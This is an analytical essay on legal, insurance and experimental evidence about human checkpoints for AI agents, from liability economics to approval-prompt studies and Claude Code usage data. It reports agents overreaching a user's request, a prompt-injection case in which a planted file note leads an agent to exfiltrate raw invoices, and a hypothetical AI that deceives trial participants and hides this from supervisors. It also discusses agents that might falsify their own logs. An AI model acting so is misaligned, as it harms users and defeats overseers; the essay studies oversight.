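Tasks also differ in risk. Suppose half the errors occur in the 5% of changes that involve unfamiliar equipment. One in 50 of those changes goes wrong, so checking one saves €36 on average. Among the rest, about one in 950 goes wrong, so a check saves an average of €1.89, slightly less than it costs. Under full liability, the company would have the technician approve those 5,000 riskier changes a year and let the agent make the other 95,000 alone. This is close to the Center for AI Policy's proposal to require approval only for the most dangerous actions.

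### Cheap approval and expensive division

A record of approval can reduce the company's share of the harm, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose the company bears 60% of the harm without approval and 30% with it. A technician who reads each request costs €2 and saves the company €2.88 in liability. One who clicks "approve" within seconds might cost €0.20 and catch nothing, but still save €1.80. The company therefore gains more from the quick click (€1.60 against €0.88), unless courts look at what the technician read.

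Splitting a task among more components makes it harder to justify a human check on each one. If a technician checks the output of every component in a ten-component pipeline, the checks cost €20 per task, while the expected harm is €6. If each component causes a tenth of the errors, checking one component prevents €0.36 of harm for €2, whereas a single check at the end can catch errors from all ten. At these prices, liability could justify one human check per task, but not one after every component.

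The company could meet that condition with either a unified agent or a modular pipeline whose parts are connected by software. Automatic checks between the parts might still be worthwhile, because a program that rejects any temperature above five degrees costs almost nothing to run. Liability thus gives the company a reason to divide the work if software can check the parts, but not if each handover needs a person.

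The standard of care could discourage specialized products. In agency law, a specialist has to meet a higher standard than a generalist. *Governing AI Agents* warns that a similar rule for AI could lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building agents for particular fields. Companies with fewer resources might then build them instead, and do so less safely.

### Who bears the harm

Several companies usually share responsibility for an agent, and each considers only its own part of the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, and that any party that doesn't face liability will invest too little in prevention. Under current law, the supervisor who approves the last step faces liability, while the designer of a faulty memory component may not.

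Developers of the most advanced AI models use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The institute's model legislation would make these developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and void contracts that force others to cover the developers' losses. Deployers would be exempt from this strict liability, so the cold-room company would have no new reason of its own to pay a technician, though the developer might require one as a condition of using the model.

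### Care and the amount of work given to agents

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have a reason to drive carefully but not to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they have a reason to do both. Taxi drivers, for example, would raise their fares to cover the expected cost of accidents, and people would take fewer rides.

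An AI agent's level of activity is how much work a company gives it. If courts consider it careless to omit the technician's check, the cold-room company pays €2 per task for the check under negligence, but it does not pay for the errors the technician misses, which cause an expected €2.40 of harm per task. Under strict liability it pays for both, or €4.40 per task. Ignoring other costs, a restaurant that values a change of setting at €3 and does not know the risk would buy it at the negligence price of €2 but not at the strict liability price of €4.40. The technician checks every change under both rules, but the agent does less work under strict liability.

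Liability is less necessary when customers know how risky each seller is. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know how likely each restaurant is to poison them will avoid the dangerous ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Sellers of agent services may have the same problem. A company that pays a technician will lose business to cheaper competitors if its customers can't tell how many errors the technician prevents.

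These results are simplest when victims can do little to protect themselves. If the restaurants could also reduce losses, say by reading a thermometer, no liability rule based only on each side's care and the harm done would lead both sides to choose the right amount of care and activity.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar conclusion about AI, arguing that the law has to regulate companies' choices to use AI at all, as well as how they design and train it. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Calo expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) criticizes courts for restricting strict liability to uncommon activities.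 If courts keep that restriction, they will have less reason to apply strict liability as more companies use agents.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose that one change in 10 billion switches on thousands of industrial freezers at once and causes a long blackout, with €50 billion of damage. The expected harm is €5 per task. A technician who catches 60% of such errors prevents €3 of that harm for €2, so society should want the check. But a company worth €1 billion can't pay more than a fiftieth of the damage, so the check saves it only €0.06 per task.

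A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

Shavell finds that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, a precaution helps a company only by reducing the chance that it has to pay damages, while under negligence a careful company doesn't have to pay them. In the blackout example, the company would need to be worth about €33 billion to keep the check under strict liability, but €20 billion would be enough under negligence if courts treated the missing check as careless. A company worth €1 billion would not have enough at stake to keep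 the check under either rule.

In Shavell's model, care is effort. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the ranking can reverse when care costs money, because a company that spends money on precautions has less left to lose in an accident. The effect would be tiny in the blackout example because the accident is so rare.

Such limits partly determine whether lawmakers should rely on liability at all. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two by who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. The cold-room company probably knows more than a regulator about its error rate and the price of a technician's time, which favours liability for spoiled food, but it could not pay for a blackout, which favours regulation of that risk.

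### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can deter catastrophes if courts calculate damages differently. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

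This could change the cold-room company's decision, but only if near misses are common enough. If the agent caused 100 small power failures for every large blackout, courts would have to award €500 million in punitive damages for each small failure to account for the €50 billion harm. The company could pay one such award. It would then expect to pay €5 per task, and the check would save it €3 if the technician caught near misses and blackouts equally well. With only ten near misses per blackout, each award would have to be €5 billion, which the company again could not pay.

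Weil acknowledges several legal obstacles. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to make them a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a particular system failed.

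Weil was responding to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who consider liability useful mainly for filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. They doubt that it can handle very large harms, and worry that strict liability could discourage innovation and that legal doctrine would change too slowly. Weil replies that legislators could set the rules in advance, since companies respond to the liability they expect, and that governments could subsidize AI's wider benefits directly, without letting developers leave the risks to others.

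A harder problem is that a company might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil accepts this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would have the damages formula give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. The technician might learn to spot small power failures before they happen but still be unable to recognize the sequence of changes that leads to a national one. The company would then avoid the punitive damages without reducing the risk of a national blackout.

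Weil would also have legislators require liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would work much like a licence, with an insurer deciding instead of a regulator. Insurance would have to be compulsory because companies that can't pay for the full harm have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

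Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful when insurers can't observe how much care their customers take, according to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004). It may then be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up the activity.

### Enforcing oversight or rewarding reliability

Governments may be able to discourage autonomy without new liability rules. Cihon (2024) argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give them tools to steer developers toward agents that allow appropriate human oversight.

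An oversight law can have this effect because it punishes companies for missing oversight even when nobody is harmed. Most such laws require only a way to intervene, but suppose one required the technician's check, and a company that skipped it had a 5% chance each year of a €4 million fine. At 100,000 tasks a year, the expected fine is €2 per task. A company that bears 30% of the harm would then save €3.08 per task by keeping the check. It would keep the check even if the agent made only one error in 5,000 tasks, because the fine does not shrink as the agent improves.

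Liability for harm works differently because it rewards any measure that reduces harm cheaply. Suppose a better model costs €0.50 more per task and cuts errors from one in 500 to one in 5,000. Under strict liability, the company's choices are these:

| Choice | Cost of precautions per task | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no technician | €0 | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| Old model with technician | €2.00 | €2.40 | €4.40 |
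| Better model, no technician | €0.50 | €0.60 | €1.10 |
| Better model with technician | €2.50 | €0.24 | €2.74 |

The company would buy the better model and stop paying the technician, and stricter liability would make it do so sooner. Weil considers this flexibility an advantage, because strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new safety measures, while negligence and regulation mostly enforce established ones. But it also means liability supports human supervision only as long as supervision is a good way to prevent harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that companies already have strong economic incentives to save money on supervisors, and that people can't practically review the hundreds of decisions a network of agents makes in succession.

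A supporter of Cihon's approach could answer that reliability is hard to demonstrate for the worst harms. At 100,000 tasks a year, the cold-room company would need 100,000 years to complete 10 billion tasks. It can't tell from its own record whether the chance of a blackout is one in 10 billion or one in a billion, so it could dismiss the technician based on a reliability it has never measured. This is a good reason to prefer an oversight duty for agents that could cause a catastrophe. The reason is much weaker for spoiled food, where the company can count about 200 errors a year.

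Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. The first is for legislators to grant immunity to companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits. This would reward human checkpoints if legislators made them a condition. The second is a no-fault scheme that could compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. But a company would save nothing by preventing errors unless its contributions to the scheme rose with them.

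### How insurers treat agents

Insurance reduces the share of the harm that a company pays for. If the cold-room company's policy covers everything above the first €1,000 of each €3,000 loss, the company bears a third of the harm, so the check saves it €1.20 and saves the insurer €2.40. If the insurer took that €2.40 off the premium of companies that kept a technician, the check would again be worth €3.60 to the company.

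Many insurers have instead moved to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, made new optional exclusions available. Its *Exclusion* (2025) applies to cover for products and completed work. It removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition is broad enough to include most agents that run on language models. The form makes no exception for output that a person has approved, so the technician's signature would not restore the company's cover.

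A companion form applies the same exclusion to general liability policies, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports. The insurer Berkley has an even broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

An insurance exclusion can strengthen the case for a checkpoint, because a solvent company that loses its cover has to pay for spoiled food itself. It does not help with the blackout, because the company still can't lose more than it owns and the victims no longer have an insurer to pay them.

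It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. In July 2026, the company that publishes the standard forms did not know how many insurers were using them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Competition may limit them, since a policy without AI cover is less attractive to companies that use AI in most of their work. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance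 Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists policies from Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL that cover risks such as poor model performance and false output. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, which are usually written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data. The startup AIUC insures agents and has written a safety standard for them, AIUC-1, according to Fortune (2025).

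The market for insuring AI agents is still far too small for the insurance requirement that Weil proposes. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have largely not priced their exposure to agents under existing kinds of insurance and that exclusions are growing, so it calls current coverage "not fit for purpose". The report says cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests special arrangements, such as a fund shared by frontier developers or a government backstop. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites an AIUC report that puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion.

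Insurers could make human approval a condition of cover, but the evidence so far is mostly advice and predictions. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises companies to take five steps before renewing a policy. The first is to document who is responsible for AI, and none is to require approval of an agent's actions. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) lists human oversight first among recommended controls. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* says underwriters may start to look at authorization controls and transaction records for agents that make purchases. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing because human safeguards are becoming less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

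Cyber insurance offers a precedent for stricter conditions. Applicants answer long questionnaires about their security, and those with better safeguards pay less. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges insurers to treat AI the same way. But Shavell's work on insurance suggests that insurers can reward only the care they can observe. An insurer can easily confirm that the cold-room software blocks a change until somebody approves it, but not that the technician reads the request first. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points out that agents often leave little record of what they did and may behave differently when given the same task twice, which makes their risk hard to price. An insurer might therefore give the same discount whether the technician spends three minutes checking a request or just clicks to approve it.

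## Experiments on whether human checkpoints work

The cold-room example assumed that a technician who reviews an agent's changes catches 60% of its errors, but reviewers can catch far fewer. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, the technician's check would cost more than it saves.

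### Professionals overseeing biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a biased AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game about repaying borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

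A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed gender bias but not nationality bias.

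Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were reluctant to follow the AI and often overrode it in favor of their own preferences. Article 14's warning about automation bias would not have helped much here, because the professionals did not trust the AI blindly. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

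A person choosing between two applicants also can't see discrimination in that one choice, because discrimination is a pattern across many choices. An auditor who has all the decisions together could find it more easily than an overseer who approves them one at a time.

### When a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Suppose a technician alone is right 70% of the time, the software alone 90%, and the two together 85%. The software has improved the technician's work, but the company would get better results by using the software alone.

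Combining people with AI brought gains when the people were better at the task and losses when the AI was better. A human checkpoint may therefore help while an agent is unreliable but start to do harm as the agent improves, as Gwern describes in chess.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update published by the same researchers in October 2026, used AI agents to search for and analyse the studies. It covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. People and AI working together outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This gives some support to modular deployment in which people do some of the parts themselves, although the comparison is exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain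 the result.

These averages measure general performance, but a checkpoint often has a narrower purpose. A technician who slightly worsens 1,000 ordinary temperature settings may still be worth having if he blocks the one setting that would have caused a blackout.

A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), shows more directly how advice can change a reviewer's mind. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the share was above 25%. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

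### Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. It concluded that the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms and give agencies and vendors a way to avoid responsibility. Green proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

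Later experiments mostly support Green's claim about ability but narrow its scope. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. The Joint Research Centre's results show that overseers can fail even when they don't trust the machine too much.

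Green wrote about government algorithms that mostly give advice, such as a score for a judge to consider. An agent acts, so its overseer has to evaluate an action, often without having followed the steps that led to it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in one of the files leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the report.

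*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four approval prompts. The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each prompt and asked each volunteer to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
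| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Better prompts reduced these approvals, mostly by giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also led people to reject slightly more of the harmless requests, which would annoy users in daily work.

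Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals are easy to defend, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone did. Excluding that call, people still approved about a third of the other overreaching actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

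Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone. People in every group reported a high sense of control, which fits Green's worry that oversight gives a false sense of security.

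### Checking an agent's finished work

Reviewing finished work gives a person more time, but errors can still be hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. On two, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

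Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 79% of the time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company that hires overseers for their familiarity with agents may get less protection than one that hires people who can do the underlying work.

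A clearer display of an agent's actions may raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of showing what a web-browsing agent had done. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this design and the ordinary log to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

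Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new design, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log. In an earlier round, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognized 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the process and 65% when a list showed the requirements, although the tasks were not evenly balanced between the two.

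Supervision does work against some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Approval fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. Its example is an agent that asks for approval 500 times a day, which leaves its reviewer less attention for each request than if it asked five times.

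*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an observational study, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue could explain this, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which code to trust. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

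*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the permission prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

But fewer prompts may not be enough. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These users approved 46% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 40% approved by people who had to decide on all 18. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to matter much. Still, the result suggests that people need a reason to look closely at a prompt, even when prompts are rare.

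### Rare errors, long tasks and hidden actions

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than an overseer would meet at work. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, while the cold-room agent gets one change in 500 wrong. A technician who reviews 100 changes a day would see about one error a week. People are usually worse at spotting rare things, so real detection rates could be lower. But the volunteers had nothing of their own at stake, and an experienced technician might do better.

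The tasks in Hossain and colleagues' study were also short, with at most 12 steps. People approved unsafe requests about as often in the longest workflows as in the shorter ones, which is mildly reassuring, but a unified long-horizon agent can take thousands of steps in a day. With the best prompt, people approved seven of the 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the same number as with the plain log. Approving a plan at the start does not solve this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who sees only the plan can't catch a mistake in one of its details.

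None of these experiments compared a modular pipeline with a unified agent on the same task, so the idea that people can check a pipeline more easily remains an inference.

The hardest case for an overseer is an agent that hides what it is doing. The agents in these experiments made mistakes, overreached or followed an attacker's instructions, but they did not tamper with the record that people used to judge them. Hossain and colleagues took their log from a separate monitor that the agent could not change. If the agent had written its own log, the log might have made people more willing to approve an unsafe request. Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely noticed that someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them.

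### Whether overseers lose their skill

An overseer who rarely does the work may gradually become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced such a system.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The six-percentage-point drop is large enough to affect patients. But the study compared two three-month periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose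 skill in this way.

Training with AI may instead improve beginners' skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the technology later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but only six doctors took part. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a more recent Norwegian trial, still describes evidence on both learning and deskilling as scarce.

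Colonoscopy also differs from overseeing an agent in that the doctor still performs the whole procedure and gets regular practice. A technician who only approves an agent's settings may never set a temperature himself, so any loss of skill could be greater. Nobody has yet measured this for overseers of agents.

### Blame without control

Suppose the cold-room company asks its technician to approve 200 changes an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent about as long, 16 seconds, on the shortest prompt, and approved 55% of unsafe requests with it. If a change spoils a restaurant's food, the technician's approval is in the log. The company can then say that a qualified person approved the change, although it gave him no realistic chance to find the error. Elish's term for someone in his position is a "moral crumple zone". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the similar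 example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that blame can move from an AI system to the people involved. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving generative AI. About a third assigned some of it to the AI. After they were told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked to divide the fault again, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. The experiment did not include a separate person who approved the AI's action, but such a person would be an obvious candidate for the same blame.

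Overseers may also have a legal reason to agree with the machine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians, with a case in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who followed it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it at 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor followed or rejected it made no meaningful difference. A doctor who expects a lawsuit therefore has little to gain from overriding the AI, even though a checkpoint is useful only if the overseer sometimes overrides it.

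Companies can also restrict an overseer's options. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone, and decision-support software limited what some of them could do. Those participants did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than the others did.

### Designs that help people find errors

Human checkpoints improve most clearly when the reviewer gets independent information about what the agent is about to do and how it got there, as in Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts. An approval button with a one-line description mostly adds a record that someone approved the action.

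Reviewers also need time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so the gap does not prove that a longer review would have caught the missed defects. Still, a checkpoint that allows only seconds to review a complex change is unlikely to work.

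People can also be asked to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The technician, for example, could choose a temperature himself before seeing the agent's. That would take longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a few consequential decisions better than 100,000 routine ones. The paper also summarizes experiments in which explanations helped only if checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

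Choosing those few decisions is hard. Reviewers for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. A law could avoid some of this disagreement by naming the actions that need approval, such as payments above a fixed sum.

Companies could also plant known errors among the real requests. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the planted errors would have to be frequent. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the common experience that a scare makes people careful for a short time. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the study, after seeing their earlier results, but practice could also explain that.

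Planted errors also measure whether the checkpoint works. If the cold-room company planted one a day, after 100 working days it would know the technician's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. A regulator could ask for that figure instead of accepting a log full of approvals. This would put Green's demand for evidence into practice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine similarly argue that the EU should require tests of human oversight.

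Some checks do not need a person. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions that broke the user's instructions or that it could not verify. With one agent, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. The monitor can enforce only clearly stated rules, such as "summary totals only". For those rules, an automatic block may protect people better than an approval prompt, but a law that counts only human approvals would give companies no credit for the block.

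## How people supervise agents in actual use

Companies that sell coding agents have begun to replace approval prompts with automatic checks similar to Hossain and colleagues' monitor. In the companies' usage data, people approve nearly every request and turn the prompts off more often the longer they use an agent, which helps explain the change. Most of the available data come from these companies and concern software development.

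### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Many concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

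People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents differently, and have not necessarily stopped supervising them. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

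Many user interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of those stops were requests for approval before an action. A checkpoint that depends on the agent's judgment is weaker than a fixed one, because the agent must first recognize the risk.

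The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks contributed to it. A licence for new models would not affect growth from those sources.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that use its models through its public API, including agents built by other companies. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model, which sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

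Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

### What people do with approval prompts

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither post gives the sample size or the period its figure covers.

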